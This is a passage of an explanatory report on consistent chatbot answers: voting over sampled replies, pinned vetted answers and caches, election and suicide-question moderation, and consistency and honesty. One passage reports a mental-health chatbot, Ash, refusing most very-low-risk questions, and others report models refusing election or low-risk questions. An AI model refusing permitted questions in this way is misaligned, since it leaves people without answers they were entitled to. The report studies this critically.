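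Asking a second model can help, though the evidence is mixed. Llama 3.1 70B repeated the same mistake on only 9.6% of the questions where Qwen2.5-14B always repeated one mistake. But in *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong option 87% of the time, and a vote among 15 models scored 84.3%, below the best single model's 90.5%. The 9.6% and 87% figures aren't directly comparable, because the 9.6% also counts questions that the second model got right, while the 87% covers only models that got the question wrong. A second model may often know the answer, but the two models can agree and still be wrong.

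### Grouping answers by meaning

Votes are easy to count when every answer is a number or a letter. A chatbot writes sentences, so software first has to decide which sampled replies give the same answer. The usual test is two-way entailment, meaning each text follows from the other. *Optimizing Agentic Reasoning with Retrieval via Synthetic Semantic Information Gain Reward* (2026) gives the example of "Einstein" and "He is Albert Einstein" as answers to the same question. A small model estimates the probability of entailment in each direction, and the answers match if both probabilities exceed a threshold.

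*Semantic Uncertainty Quantification Needs Factual Equivalence* (2026) describes how the groups form. The software compares each new answer with the existing groups and opens a new one if none matches. It can then measure how scattered the answers are with semantic entropy. In a simplified version, if pₖ is the share of draws in group k, the entropy is

H = −Σₖ pₖ ln pₖ

The entropy H is 0 when all draws agree, 0.33 for a 90/10 split, 0.67 for 60/40 and 0.69 for 50/50. For the shop, the share of the largest group is easier to interpret, because 60/40 and 50/50 have almost the same entropy.

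Two-way entailment can be too strict. *Improving Uncertainty Quantification in Large Language Models via Semantic Embeddings* (2024) shows that this test separates two correct descriptions of mammals because one adds "like humans and dogs". If all 25 of the shop's draws give 30 days but ten also tell customers to keep the receipt, the vote could split 15 to 10. The researchers prefer to compare embeddings. *Embedding Semantic Entropy* (2026) also compares embeddings, but first attaches the question to each answer, because "30 days" means little without it.

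Neither method matches human judgement perfectly. In *Estimating Semantic Alphabet Size for LLM Uncertainty Quantification* (2025), entailment and an embedding method agreed with a human rater on roughly 79–89% of pairs of answers. For a returns policy, embeddings may also group "within 14 days" with "within 30 days", for the same reason that a semantic cache confuses similar questions.

The shop can avoid much of this difficulty by having the model end each draw with a fixed line, such as "Returnable: yes. Days: 30." Wang and colleagues similarly counted only the text after "The answer is". The shop still has to choose one full reply from the winning group, and that reply may contain details that no other draw mentions, such as free return postage. The shop should remove such details or check them separately, since they were not part of the vote.

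### Why the draws should cover several wordings

If one wording of a question leads the model towards B, repeating that wording doesn't remove the bias. *Paraphrase Consensus Is Not Self-Consistency* (2026), a study of models that control robots, separates this bias from random variation. Random variation shrinks in proportion to 1/K as the number of draws K grows, while the bias stays the same. A vote over several wordings averages their biases, which may cancel, though they did not in the robot tests.

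Suppose "Can I return shoes I have worn once?" gets the right answer in 45% of draws, and four other wordings each get it in 70%. With 25 draws of the first wording, there is a 69% chance that the wrong answer comes up more often. With five draws of each wording, the chance is about 6%. Spreading the draws would do worse if the shop had started with the best wording and added four bad ones.

Wording matters less when the model is almost always right. On the law school test, three sets of instructions made almost no difference to the strongest models. But *JudgeSense* (2026) found that when models judge texts, rewording the prompt reduced agreement on all four tasks tested, by more than the variation between repeated draws. *On Robustness and Reliability of Benchmark-Based Evaluation of LLMs* (2025) found that the number of distinct answers rose with each added paraphrase.

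The cache will serve the stored answer to customers who phrase the question differently, so the shop should take several wordings from its logs and count the votes for each one separately. If A wins under three wordings and B under two, the total may favour A, but the split may mean that the wordings don't all ask the same question or that the model is reacting to an irrelevant word.

### How settled are a model's answers?

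Hosseini, Khanna and Pierce (2026), in *The Judgment-Consequence Gap*, give an idea of how often repeated answers agree on questions of judgement. They gave 12 models cases in which two patients need the same scarce treatment, such as a kidney, and one of them has smoked, drunk heavily or otherwise harmed their health. They tested seven of the models both with and without extended reasoning, for a total of 19 configurations. Each configuration answered ten times per condition at temperature 1, in separate sessions.

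For each configuration, the researchers calculated the share of the ten runs that gave the most common answer. The median share across configurations ranged from 63% to 84%, depending on the question. The runs agreed most on whether the patient was responsible for the harmful behaviour, when the scale had five points. For a typical configuration, a cache that stored one answer at random would therefore have had a roughly 16–37% chance of storing something other than the most common answer.

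These were ratings on five- or seven-point scales, so "agree" and "strongly agree" counted as different answers. A yes-or-no conclusion would probably have been more stable. But ten runs make answers look more consistent than they are, because some option will come up most often by luck alone. Hosseini and colleagues give 20% as the chance level for a five-point scale, but if ten ratings were random, the most common one would make up about 38% of them on average.

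The study also shows that the models' settled answer can differ from the one most people in it gave. When asked who should receive the kidney, the models' answer was to decide at random in 82.6% of runs, while 67.6% of human participants chose the patient without the harmful habit. No outside standard makes either choice correct. A hospital that stored the most common answer to such a question would be adopting the models' moral view.

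### A rule for deciding what to store

The shop could combine these findings in the following procedure. The numbers are examples, and it should test its own.

1. Leave out questions whose answer depends on the customer's account or personal circumstances, or changes within hours.
2. Take 25 draws with the response cache turned off, five for each of five wordings.
3. Group the draws by conclusion and find the largest group. Treat the answer as settled if that group has at least 20 draws and comes first under every wording.
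4. If the result falls just short, take another 25 draws and apply the same 80% standard to all 50.
5. Check the leading answer against the written policy, however many votes it received.
6. Store the answer, leave the question uncached or send it to a person, according to the table below.

If the wordings behave alike, an answer that the model gives in 90% of draws gets at least 20 of 25 votes about 97% of the time, compared with about 3% for an answer that it gives in 60% of draws. Requiring 20 votes therefore screens out most divided questions, but a wrong answer that the model gives in 90% of draws would pass just as often as a correct one.

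The fourth step concentrates extra draws on the questions where they can change the winning answer. In *Route-Verify-Vote* (2026), 457 of 1,000 questions got the same answer in all 16 draws. Another 16 draws changed the winner for 33 of the 201 questions whose leading answer was at most six votes ahead.

The fifth step needs a reliable check, because replacing the winner of a vote can turn a right answer into a wrong one. *When Does Overriding the Majority Vote Help?* (2026) found that a second model could improve on a weaker model's votes, but did not show that this was better than using the more accurate model alone. For a question about returns, the written returns policy is stronger evidence than another model's answer. A language model can find the relevant passage, and a staff member can confirm that it supports the answer.

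| Draws | Written policy | What the shop does |
|---|---|---|
| Agree | Supports the answer | Stores it |
| Agree | Contradicts the answer | Stores nothing and sends the question to a person |
| Agree | Doesn't cover the question | Sends it to a person if money or safety is at stake, otherwise leaves it uncached |
| Disagree | Supports one of the answers | Has a person confirm the supported answer, then stores it, even if it lost the vote |
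| Disagree | Doesn't cover the question | States the disagreement, or sends the question to a person |

A shop can leave a question like "Which of these boots looks smarter?" uncached, but not a question about refunds. When a person chooses what to store, the shop can pin it as an approved answer.

When informed people disagree on a question, such as whether to wear new leather boots in the rain, the shop can store a reply that explains both views, so everyone still gets the same text. It should not do this just because the model's sampled answers differ. If the policy allows 30 days, for example, a reply saying that opinions vary would be false.

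### When the extra draws pay off

The shop pays for the vote once per stored answer, and the benefit grows with the number of customers who receive it. Suppose grouping and checking cost as much as five draws, so that choosing an answer costs 30 model calls in all. Without a cache, each customer costs one call. For the 60/40 question, a vote among 25 draws lowers the chance of storing B from 40% to 15.4%:

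| Customers who get the stored answer | Model calls per customer | Wrong answers avoided, compared with storing one draw |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 3 | 2.5 |
| 300 | 0.1 | 74 |
| 10,000 | 0.003 | 2,460 |

The middle row roughly matches a shop that has 10,000 customers a month and renews the answer every night. If a question comes up fewer than 30 times before its answer expires, this procedure costs more than having no cache. Most questions in general chat rarely repeat, so an operator should run the vote only for questions that appear often in its logs.

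Sampling can also stop early when the draws agree. Ding simulated this on the collected answers and needed an average of 19.8 draws instead of 50, with the same error rate. The reduction comes from questions the model answers consistently, including those it consistently gets wrong, so the answer must still be checked against the policy.

The shop could also save money by using answers that customers have already received. It could let the model answer the first 25 customers normally, then group those replies and choose one to store. Collecting the replies would cost nothing extra and would cover the ways people actually word the question, but those 25 customers could still get contradictory answers.

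Paying a staff member to spend five minutes reading the policy could easily cost more than generating 25 short replies. For a question that the policy clearly answers, the shop could skip the vote and have the staff member approve a single draft.

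## How are approved answers fixed for sensitive questions, and do they hold up?

To pin an answer, the operator has to approve a text, decide which questions it answers, serve it instead of a reply written by the model, and keep it current. If all of this works, everyone who asks one of those questions gets the same checked answer. For questions about elections and suicide, however, chatbot companies have mostly fixed a refusal, a link or a banner and left the answer itself to the model.

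### From a question to a pinned answer

*Asynchronous Verified Semantic Caching for Tiered LLM Architectures* (Singh, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes how large search and assistant systems fill a store of vetted answers. The operator searches its logs for frequent questions, and a larger model, human reviewers or both then produce a high-quality answer to each. The chatbot can serve these answers but can't change them.

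The shoe shop should choose questions for approved answers by how much harm a wrong answer would do, as well as by how often customers ask them. It might hear "Do your shoes contain latex?" only twice a month, but a wrong answer could cause an allergic reaction. The questions it picks should also have one right answer for everyone who asks.

The record for a pinned answer could look like this:

| Part of the record | Entry for the returns question |
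|---|---|
| Question | Can I return shoes I have worn once? |
| Approved text | "You can return full-price shoes within 30 days of delivery, even if you have worn them once. Other rules apply to sale shoes and faulty shoes." |
| Wordings | "Do you take back lightly worn shoes?", "Can I send back shoes I wore one time?" and others from the logs |
| Exclusions | Sale shoes, faulty shoes, orders from abroad |
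| Source | Returns policy of 1 October |
| Owner | The returns manager |
| Review date | 1 January, or earlier if the policy changes |
| Fallback | A link to the returns policy |

The approved text states which cases it covers, so if the software wrongly matches it to a question about sale shoes, the customer can at least see that the 30-day period applies to full-price ones. A second person should compare the text with the policy before it goes live, because every customer who gets the answer would see any error.

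The exclusions cover questions that resemble the pinned one but need a different answer. A customer who writes "I wore them once and the sole came off" also wants to return worn shoes, but the rules for faulty goods apply. A list of words such as "broken" and "faulty" would miss this message, so the shop should add examples from its logs.

The chatbot has to look for a pinned answer before it searches the ordinary cache or calls the model. When the shop pins an answer, it should also delete older cached answers to the same question. Otherwise, a customer whose wording doesn't match the pinned entry could still get one of them. Pasting the approved text into the model's instructions is a weaker method, because the model may reword it or leave out a condition. But it is still useful for follow-up questions such as "What if I lost the receipt?", because the model is less likely to contradict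 the pinned answer when the text is in its instructions.

The owner is responsible for the text after it goes live. A review date, unlike a time to live, prompts a person to check the answer. If nobody checks it by that date, the shop could keep serving a returns rule for a few more days, but it should serve the fallback link in place of any answer that includes a deadline.

Finally, the shop should log questions that went to the model instead of getting a pinned answer, especially those that came close to a pinned question. Each week, the owner can add the ones that should have matched to the wordings and the ones that shouldn't to the exclusions. The log should include the model's replies so the owner can check whether any contradicted the approved text.

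### When pinning makes errors more common

A pinned answer can still reach the wrong customer. In the last experiment of the banking study, the cache gave a wrong answer to 3.8% of questions and sent 22.4% to the model. Suppose the approved texts are all correct and the model gets a share e of questions wrong. Without pinning, a share e of customers read a wrong answer. With pinning, the share is

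0.038 + 0.224e

| Model's own error rate | Customers with a wrong answer after pinning |
|---|---|
| 40% | 12.8% |
| 10% | 6.0% |
| 4.9% | 4.9% |
| 1% | 4.0% |

With matching of this quality, 4.9% of the cache's hits return the wrong answer, so pinning reduces errors only if the model is wrong more often than that. If the model is wrong 1% of the time, pinning would quadruple the number of customers who read a wrong answer. The shop can avoid this by serving the pinned text only for wordings that a person has approved. Mismatches then become rare, but more customers get a generated answer.

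### How Krites extends vetted answers to new wordings

Singh and colleagues at Apple designed a system called Krites to let vetted answers reach more people without loosening the similarity threshold. It has a read-only static tier of vetted answers and a dynamic tier that stores answers the model writes for users. A new question goes to the static tier first, and the user gets a vetted answer if the closest stored question passes the threshold. Otherwise, the system searches the dynamic tier and, if that fails too, calls the model.

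Many systems already store vetted answers in a static tier, alongside a dynamic tier. Krites adds a background check for questions that fall somewhat short of the static tier's similarity threshold. A language model reads the new question, the closest vetted question and its answer, and judges whether that answer would have been acceptable. If so, Krites stores the vetted answer in the dynamic tier under the new wording.

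For example, the static tier may hold a vetted answer to "Can my dog have honey?" when somebody asks "What's the word on my dog having honey?" The two questions aren't similar enough for a hit, so this person gets an answer from the dynamic tier or the model. The judge then approves the match, and the next person who uses that wording gets the vetted answer.

Singh and colleagues tested Krites on the Chatbot Arena prompts and web searches from the vCache study. They used the first 20% of each set to choose questions for the static tier and replayed the rest.

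| Test | Vetted answers, ordinary tiers | Vetted answers, Krites | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chatbot Arena prompts | 8.2% of requests | 19.4% | 2.4 times |
| Web searches | 2.2% | 8.6% | 3.9 times |

The total number of cache hits stayed the same, but more of them returned a vetted answer. However, the questions in the static tier had made up 60% of earlier requests, so most people who asked a vetted question probably still didn't get the vetted answer.

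The judge in this simulation was perfect because Singh and colleagues took its verdicts from the same labels that defined a correct match. They describe the result as an upper bound for any real judge. In a separate check, Claude Opus 4.5 judged 100 borderline pairs and agreed with human reviewers on 99, but with a sample this small, the true disagreement rate could be as high as 5%. Singh and colleagues don't say whether the one disagreement was a wrong approval or a wrong rejection, and only a wrong approval would give users a wrong answer.

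Even a small rate of wrong approvals can matter if most pairs don't match. Suppose the judge reads 1,000 pairs, approves all 100 that match, and wrongly approves 1% of the other 900. Then 9 of the 109 approved wordings, or about 8%, lead to a wrong answer. Singh and colleagues' formula, which multiplies the judge's rate of false approvals by the traffic to approved wordings, would give about 1%. In their simulation, nearly every question that missed the static tier went to the judge, so most pairs probably didn't match. An operator could restrict the judge to closer pairs, which would also save money, but fewer people would then get vetted answers. Krites also often exceeded its error budget in the comparison with Surplus.

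Krites also makes vetted answers harder to withdraw. Each approval puts another copy of the answer in the dynamic tier, so a shop that corrects the original must also find and delete the copies. A later question can match one of the new wordings and receive the vetted answer before a judge has compared that question with the vetted one. For sensitive subjects, the shop could use the judge only to suggest new wordings and have the answer's owner approve them.

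### Election questions in 2024

Microsoft and Google began to block election questions after outside researchers found errors. In October 2023, the non-profits AI Forensics and AlgorithmWatch tested Microsoft's chatbot Copilot during elections in Bavaria, Hesse and Switzerland. A third of its answers contained factual errors, according to AI Forensics' *(S)elected Moderation*. After further investigations and a request for information from the European Commission, both companies added what AI Forensics calls "moderation layers", which make their chatbots refuse questions about elections.

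AI Forensics' *Chatbots* (2024), which summarizes an audit from July 2024, reports that Gemini's moderation was 98% consistent and Copilot's 50%. The web version of ChatGPT had no additional moderation for elections. The audit also found large differences between languages. Stanusch, Çetin and colleagues (2025) describe the research in a paper that covers ten languages and the European Parliament and US presidential elections.

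Democracy Reporting International's *When Misinformation Becomes Disinformation* describes a similar gap in Copilot's coverage before the European elections. Copilot refused every question in English and Portuguese and referred users to Bing. In some other languages it refused only certain questions, with no pattern that the researchers could see.

When Copilot did give specific answers, 11 of 30 were partly or completely wrong. If it had refused those questions too, voters would have avoided the 11 flawed answers but lost the 19 sound ones. Pinned answers could have prevented the errors while keeping the sound answers. For example, Copilot was usually wrong about where to appeal against the election result. That answer would have been a good one to pin, because each country's election authority can settle the question and the answer is the same for every voter in the country.

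The companies clearly tried to ensure that their chatbots would refuse, but a high consistency score doesn't show whether they also fixed the wording. These refusals look like fixed text, especially when each one refers the user to a search engine, though a model instructed to refuse could also write nearly the same sentence every time.

Outside testing helped close some of the gaps, but new products could still open others. AlgorithmWatch reports that its work on three German state elections in 2024 made Copilot's safeguards substantially more reliable for questions in German. AI Forensics' *Searching for Moderation* found that ChatGPT's search feature, which OpenAI launched late that year, moderated election questions much less consistently than Copilot and Gemini and did not always treat the same question the same way.

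### What companies did for the 2026 US midterms

For the midterm elections of November 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic relied more on outside sources of voting information. According to OpenAI (2024), the company was already working with the association of the states' chief election officials in 2024, and ChatGPT referred Americans to CanIVote.org when they asked where or how to vote.

On 20 October 2026, OpenAI announced in *Election information and safeguards in 2026* that ChatGPT now includes data from the non-profit Democracy Works on registration, deadlines, voting locations and other requirements. Democracy Works compiles the data with state and local officials and monitors changes during the election period. According to Tech Policy Press' *How OpenAI, Google and Anthropic Plan to Handle the 2026 US Midterms*, OpenAI also gets election results from the Associated Press and uses web search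 to add links to sources.

Anthropic uses the same non-profit, Democracy Works, differently. Civic Tech Field Guide's *Claude's elections data integration* explains that when someone on Claude.ai asks about registration, polling places, election dates or ballots, a banner directs them to the non-profit's TurboVote service. Tech Policy Press points out that the banner accompanies the generated answer rather than replacing it. A voter could therefore read a wrong deadline from the model next to a link to the right one.

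Anthropic also tries to keep generated answers current through web search. In April 2026, it reported a test of over 200 questions about the midterms, each in three versions, for a total of more than 600 prompts. Claude Opus 4.7 searched the web in 92% of cases and Claude Sonnet 4.6 in 95%. The test didn't measure whether the answers were right or the same for everyone.

Google's announcement on 9 September was more general. In *How we’re supporting the 2026 U.S. midterm elections*, Richardson (2026) writes that the company takes seriously its responsibility to provide trustworthy information to people looking for polling sites, debates and results. A chatbot could do this with a fixed reply, a link or a generated answer.

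| Chatbot | What voters see | What is fixed |
|---|---|---|
| Copilot and Gemini, 2024 | A refusal that refers them to a search engine | The decision to refuse, with gaps; the text only looks fixed |
| ChatGPT, 2026 | Voting information from Democracy Works | The source of the facts; nothing shows that the wording is fixed |
| Claude, 2026 | A banner and a generated answer | The banner's link; the answer can vary |

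For dates and addresses, a shared source may be enough, because two voters who get the same deadline in different words have received the same information. A shared source is also easier to correct than a set of pinned texts, because the data provider can update a polling place once for all replies. The model can still misread the data or leave out a condition, such as a different deadline for registering by post.

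### Suicide questions

Replies about suicide have to fit the person as well as the question. In October 2024, Ryan McBain of the research organisation RAND and his colleagues asked each of three models 30 questions about suicide, 100 times per question. Thirteen clinicians had rated the risk of each question on a five-point scale. The researchers classed each of the 9,000 replies as direct or indirect. An indirect reply might decline to give statistics or refer the user elsewhere.

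GPT-4o mini, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro consistently withheld direct answers to very-high-risk questions about suicide, and the first two always answered very-low-risk ones, according to 404 Media's *ChatGPT Answered 'High Risk' Questions About Suicide, New Study Finds*. For questions between these extremes, the replies matched clinicians' risk ratings poorly. GPT-4o mini directly answered 78% of high-risk questions, Claude 69% and Gemini 20%, according to Live Science's *'Extremely alarming': ChatGPT and Gemini respond to high-risk questions about suicide*.

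Although GPT-4o mini's average was 78%, it answered one high-risk question all 100 times, one of the researchers told the Harvard Gazette's *How close are we to having chatbots officially offer counseling* (2025). The researchers considered this consistent behaviour wrong. *Are artificial intelligence chatbots safe for suicide risk assessment?* summarises another study in which consistency was a problem, because GPT-4o recommended admitting every veteran in a set of cases to hospital, regardless of urgency.

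The models also left low-risk questions unanswered. The clinicians had rated a question about the best online resources for someone with suicidal thoughts as low-risk, but GPT-4o mini tended not to answer it. Gemini generally didn't answer low-risk questions at all. A list of reliable resources is a good candidate for a pinned answer, since it is much the same for everyone in a country and a refusal could do harm.

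FOX 10 Phoenix's *Study warns AI chatbots may mishandle suicide-related questions* reports that when the models declined to answer, they typically suggested professionals, friends or a crisis line. A model trained to respond this way would give the same advice in varying words, so similar advice doesn't show that the text was fixed. The researchers tested the models through cloud services for developers, so the test would not have included any banners that the companies add to their own apps.

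Stamatis, Meyerhoff and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Simulations*, repeated the test with newer OpenAI models. The table shows their results alongside those for GPT-4o mini.

| Model | Direct answers, very low risk | High risk | Very high risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini | 100% | 78% | 0% |
| GPT-5 | 100% | 34% | 0% |
| GPT-5.1 | 100% | 79% | 14% |
| GPT-5.2 | 100% | 56% | 0.2% |

The rate for high-risk questions more than doubled from GPT-5 to GPT-5.1 and then fell. An operator that relied on the model to avoid risky replies would have given users noticeably riskier ones after a routine update. A pinned reply would have stayed the same, which is probably the strongest argument for pinning in this field.

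The same study shows that a cautious system can be evasive even when questions carry very little risk. It also tested Ash, a chatbot for mental health support, which never answered the high-risk questions directly. But Ash directly answered only 5% of the very-low-risk questions, compared with 27% of the low-risk and 18% of the medium-risk ones. Most of the researchers work for Ash's maker, Slingshot AI, and they present its behaviour as better matched to the risk, but the figures for the very-low-risk questions suggest the opposite.

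### A fixed banner beside a free reply

The app Ash keeps its standard crisis message separate from the conversation. A classifier, software that sorts messages into categories, monitors what the user writes independently of the model that replies. If the classifier confirms a risk of suicide, the app displays a banner with crisis resources and ways to reach a person. The model can meanwhile continue the conversation, for example if the user is talking about a suicide attempt from years ago.

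This is the clearest example here of a fixed response that users actually receive, and it avoids a common weakness of crisis scripts. If a script replaces the whole reply, someone who mentions a past crisis may get a phone number instead of a response to what they said. Stamatis and colleagues also warn against judging a reply only by whether it contains a crisis line number.

The banner still depends on the classifier recognising the risk. The researchers sampled 20,000 real conversations from September and December 2025 and had a language model flag possible mentions of suicide or self-harm. The classifier had caught 456 of the flagged conversations. Clinicians reviewed the other 344 and confirmed a risk in 80. If all 456 were real cases, the classifier missed 80 of 536, or about 15%.

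In 77 of the 80 missed cases, the model itself gave the user crisis resources. One user had agreed on a code with Ash in which shapes and colours stood for self-harm and levels of danger. Later messages in this code didn't trigger the classifier, but the model interpreted them correctly. No list of wordings would have covered that conversation, so a pinned reply isn't enough on its own. The other three cases involved self-harm without a clear mention of suicide. More may exist, because clinicians saw only the conversations the language model had flagged.

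### What the law requires operators to send

California's Senate Bill 243, which the governor approved in October 2025, applies to companion chatbots, meaning systems that can meet a user's social needs over many conversations. The text of the law, *Companion chatbots* (California Legislature, 2025), bars operators from offering such a chatbot without a protocol to prevent content that encourages suicide or self-harm. The protocol must include a notification that refers users to a crisis line or similar service if they express suicidal thoughts.

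The law does not prescribe the wording of the notification or require that everyone get the same one, so an operator could pin one text or let the model write a new referral each time. But some of the law's other requirements resemble good practice for pinned answers. Operators must publish details of the protocol on their websites and, from July 2027, report every year how often they sent the notification. That count leaves out people who should have received a notification and didn't. Chatbots used only for customer service are exempt, which would include the shoe shop's.

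Another bill, AB 1988, would specify much more of the message. The California Board of Behavioral Sciences' *Bill Analysis* (2026) describes the version of 14 April 2026. If a user expresses an intent to harm themselves or others, the chatbot would have to acknowledge their distress without judgement, encourage them to seek human support and display 988, the national crisis line number. It would also have to tell them that many people feel relief after a short conversation with a trained counsellor.

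If the user did so again within 72 hours, the chatbot would stop generating replies until a human moderator had reviewed the conversation. Until then, the user would see only the required message, which would come close to pinning the entire reply. A false alarm would do more harm than it does with a banner, because a user whose message the software had misread would lose the conversation until a moderator was free. The bill tries to limit such errors by requiring analysis of context as well as keywords. CalMatters' *AB 1988* (2026) lists the bill as having reached the state Senate on 21 May 2026.

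California added other duties in September 2026, when the governor signed Senate Bill 1119, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Newsom signs bills that aim to make social media, AI chatbots safer* (2026). The bill requires operators of companion chatbots to assess risks and, in certain cases, to notify parents if their child has threatened self-harm.

Some companies go beyond giving a referral and refuse to discuss the subject. Meta said in 2025 that its chatbots would no longer discuss suicide or self-harm with teenagers and would direct them to expert resources, according to Castanet's *California governor signs law to protect kids from the risks of AI*. This guards against dangerous replies, but a teenager who asks how to support a suicidal friend may get only a referral.

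### Who decides the wording

The person who knows the facts is not always the right person to choose the wording. In the shoe shop, the returns manager can do both. For voting information in ChatGPT, Democracy Works and election officials supply the facts, and OpenAI decides how they appear. California currently lets operators word their own crisis messages, but under AB 1988 legislators would decide what the messages say. McBain suggested that clinicians set the standard that companies test their models against, and told 404 Media, "I don't think self-regulation is a good recipe."

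Pinning an answer matters most when its wording can favour one side. A comparison of two candidates is much harder to keep neutral than an answer about a registration deadline, because the choice of topics can help one candidate even if every sentence is true. A biased pinned answer would push all voters who read it the same way, though critics could quote it and ask the company to defend or change it.

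Refusals can be one-sided too. Suppose a company uses a list of names to block requests for reasons to vote for particular candidates. If one party replaces its candidate and nobody updates the list, the chatbot will argue for the new candidate but refuse to argue for the opponent. Neither reply would look biased on its own. To find the problem, the company has to ask the chatbot the same question about every candidate, in every language it supports, and repeat the test whenever the candidates change.

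The shop can apply the same test to its returns answer by asking about full-price, sale and faulty shoes in turn. It can also show the approval date and a link to the policy below each pinned answer. Customers could then tell they were reading the shop's approved rule, and anyone whose case didn't fit could check the policy or ask for a person.

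## Does giving everyone the same answer make a chatbot more honest?

Giving everyone the same answer makes it easier to hold the operator accountable, but it doesn't make the answer true, and it can mislead people about how settled the answer is. For example, a chatbot would mislead every customer if it told them all that a shoe shop never takes back worn shoes when the shop's policy allows them to be returned within 30 days.

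Honesty also requires more than avoiding false statements. Presenting a guess as a firm view gives a false impression of how certain the speaker is, even if the guess is right. A chatbot can be judged by this standard without settling whether a language model has beliefs, because the operator chooses which answers to store and how to present them.

### The case for one answer

The most familiar argument is equal treatment. In *Information-Consistent Language Model Recommendations through Group Relative Policy Optimization*, Prabhune, Padmanabhan and Dutta (2025) argue that equivalent requests should get the same information unless a relevant fact, such as a patient's age or pregnancy, justifies a different answer. They say, for example, that all new employees should hear the same account of company policy, and that an answer about a warranty shouldn't depend on how the customer words the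 question.

A shared answer is also easier to check. Suppose a journalist asks the shop's chatbot about worn shoes and gets a wrong answer. Without a cache, the shop can call the mistake rare, and the journalist would have to ask many more times to show otherwise. The shop can't easily say that about a cached answer, because thousands of customers may have read the same text.

Storing the answer also stops people from repeating a question until they get the reply they want. If the model wrongly promises a 60-day return period 10% of the time, a customer who asks ten times has a 65% chance of seeing that promise at least once. Persistent customers would then have a screenshot to argue with that others lack. An exact-match cache prevents this only for identical wordings, so customers can still rephrase the question.

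### Does the law require consistency?

Prabhune and colleagues call consistency a "legal imperative" and cite four disputes, but they don't analyse any of them. As they describe the cases, *Mobley v. Workday* and *Harper v. Sirius XM* allege hiring bias, *Raine v. OpenAI* is a wrongful-death claim, and in the fourth, a tribunal in British Columbia found liability for a chatbot's misstatement.

These descriptions don't show that varying answers are unlawful in themselves. A hiring tool that rejected every older applicant would be consistent but biased, and a misstatement does more damage if every customer receives it. The researchers also say their position fits the EU's AI Act and a US government framework for managing AI risks, but the principles they name are trustworthiness, reliability and non-discrimination, which don't require identical replies.

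Their experiment doesn't settle whether the advice itself became more equal either. They trained a small model, Llama 3.2 1B, to answer more consistently and tested it on questions about jobs and investments, each in a male and a female version. They compared the replies by their entropy,

H = −Σ p(v) log p(v)

where p(v) is the share of the text that consists of symbol v. This measures how varied the text is and ignores what it claims. For example, "30 days" and "60 days" have exactly the same entropy because each consists of seven different characters.

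Before training, the average entropy for job questions was 4.56 for the male versions and 4.62 for the female versions. After training, it was 4.56 for both. The gap before training may have been due to chance, since a gap at least that large would appear about 7% of the time if there were no real difference. For investment questions, that probability was 16%.

### What a fixed answer hides

Caching a chatbot's answers stops customers from repeating a question until they get a better reply, but it also stops them from discovering that the model is unsure. Without a cache, if the model gives one answer 60% of the time and a contradictory answer 40% of the time, a customer who asks twice will see the contradiction almost half the time.

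In *The Impact of Revealing Large Language Model Stochasticity on Trust*, Swoopes, Holloway and Glassman (2025) showed 19 people at their university one GPT-4 reply to a question and, separately, ten replies to the same question. One question was a riddle about which of three people has an elder brother. Keira is the eldest child in her family and has a brother, Clarissa is the youngest in hers and has a brother, and Olive is the youngest in hers and has a sister.

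The paper reproduces ten replies to a question whose correct answer is Clarissa. Eight begin by naming Keira, and several of those go on to contradict themselves. A cache that stored one of these eight replies would give everyone the wrong name with no sign that anything was wrong. One participant was inclined to trust a single reply because they had nothing better to go on, but took conflicting replies to mean that the model didn't know the answer.

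Agreement among a model's answers about whether Jupiter is denser than Saturn reassured participants. One said that if the main answer was always the same, they wouldn't even check Google. Another inferred that the model was very confident and might be using a reliable source. Agreement among separately generated answers is weak evidence that they are right, and ten copies of one cached answer add no evidence, but a customer can't tell which they are seeing.

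Although some participants saw variation as a warning, one thought the differing replies showed how much the system knew, and another found them more human. The questionnaires showed no significant effect of seeing ten replies instead of one, though a study of 19 people could easily miss such an effect.

Caching also hides information from people who test chatbots from outside. In *Beyond One Output* (2026), professionals who work with language models said that a single output can give a misleading picture of a model. One of these professionals, before developers had direct access to the model, had her husband and a graduate student run prompts by hand in ChatGPT hundreds of times to find rare behaviour. A response cache would have returned the same text each time they repeated a prompt. Caching makes it easier to audit the operator's answers but harder to audit the underlying model.

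### How people respond to agreement and contradiction

In the most direct experiment, *One vs. Many*, Lee, Son and colleagues (2024) asked 252 people which European country has the most Nobel laureates in science, then showed them one, two or three passages from an AI assistant. Some passages gave the right answer, the United Kingdom, and others said Germany. The researchers prepared the passages with ChatGPT and edited them so that those with the same answer differed only in wording.

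The table covers participants whose first answer differed from the assistant's. It shows how many ended up with the assistant's answer, or with the majority answer if the passages disagreed.

| Passages shown | Began wrong, assistant right | Began right, assistant wrong |
|---|---|---|
| One | 11 of 12 | 3 of 3 |
| Two that agree | 14 of 14 | 7 of 7 |
| Three that agree | 11 of 12 | 8 of 9 |
| Two against one | 27 of 38 | 11 of 16 |

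People followed the assistant about as readily when it was wrong as when it was right. A single passage was almost as persuasive as several that agreed (14 of 15 people, compared with 40 of 42), so a stored answer probably looks no more certain than an ordinary reply on first reading. Contradiction had a larger effect, reducing the share who followed the assistant to 38 of 54 (70%).

Contradictory passages lowered participants' opinion of the AI's abilities and improved their scores on three questions about the text. Scores improved with two passages but not with three, perhaps because some participants who read three went with the majority.

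These results come from one trivia question, and participants couldn't look anything up. The final answer was also part of a reading test, so some people may have reported what the passages said without believing it.

Kim, Vaughan and colleagues (2025) tested a larger range of questions in *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*, giving 308 people prepared replies from a fictional assistant called Theta. People agreed with a wrong answer 83.3% of the time when its explanation was consistent, but 69.7% of the time when the explanation contradicted itself. In one self-contradictory reply, Theta said that more than two-thirds of South Americans live in Brazil, then gave populations of 213 million for Brazil and 430 million for the continent.

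The contradictions were within a single reply, and only three of the twelve wrong explanations contained one. They arose by accident, so other differences between the questions may explain part of the gap. *Presenting Large Language Models as Companions Affects What Mental Capacities People Attribute* (2025) reports a later experiment in which inconsistency lowered people's average confidence in their answers from 5.24 to 4.68 but had no reliable effect on their accuracy. Contradictions seem to make people less sure, but the evidence that they lead people to the right answer is mixed.

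In *More Isn't Always Better* (Tsuchiya and Baba, 2026), 348 people made predictions, such as whether a defendant would reoffend, with advice from one, three or five AI advisers that were each right 70% of the time. People relied too much on advisers that largely agreed. A single dissenting adviser reduced the pressure to conform, but wide disagreement confused people. The advisers were different models, so the result is only a rough guide to how people would react to several answers from one model.

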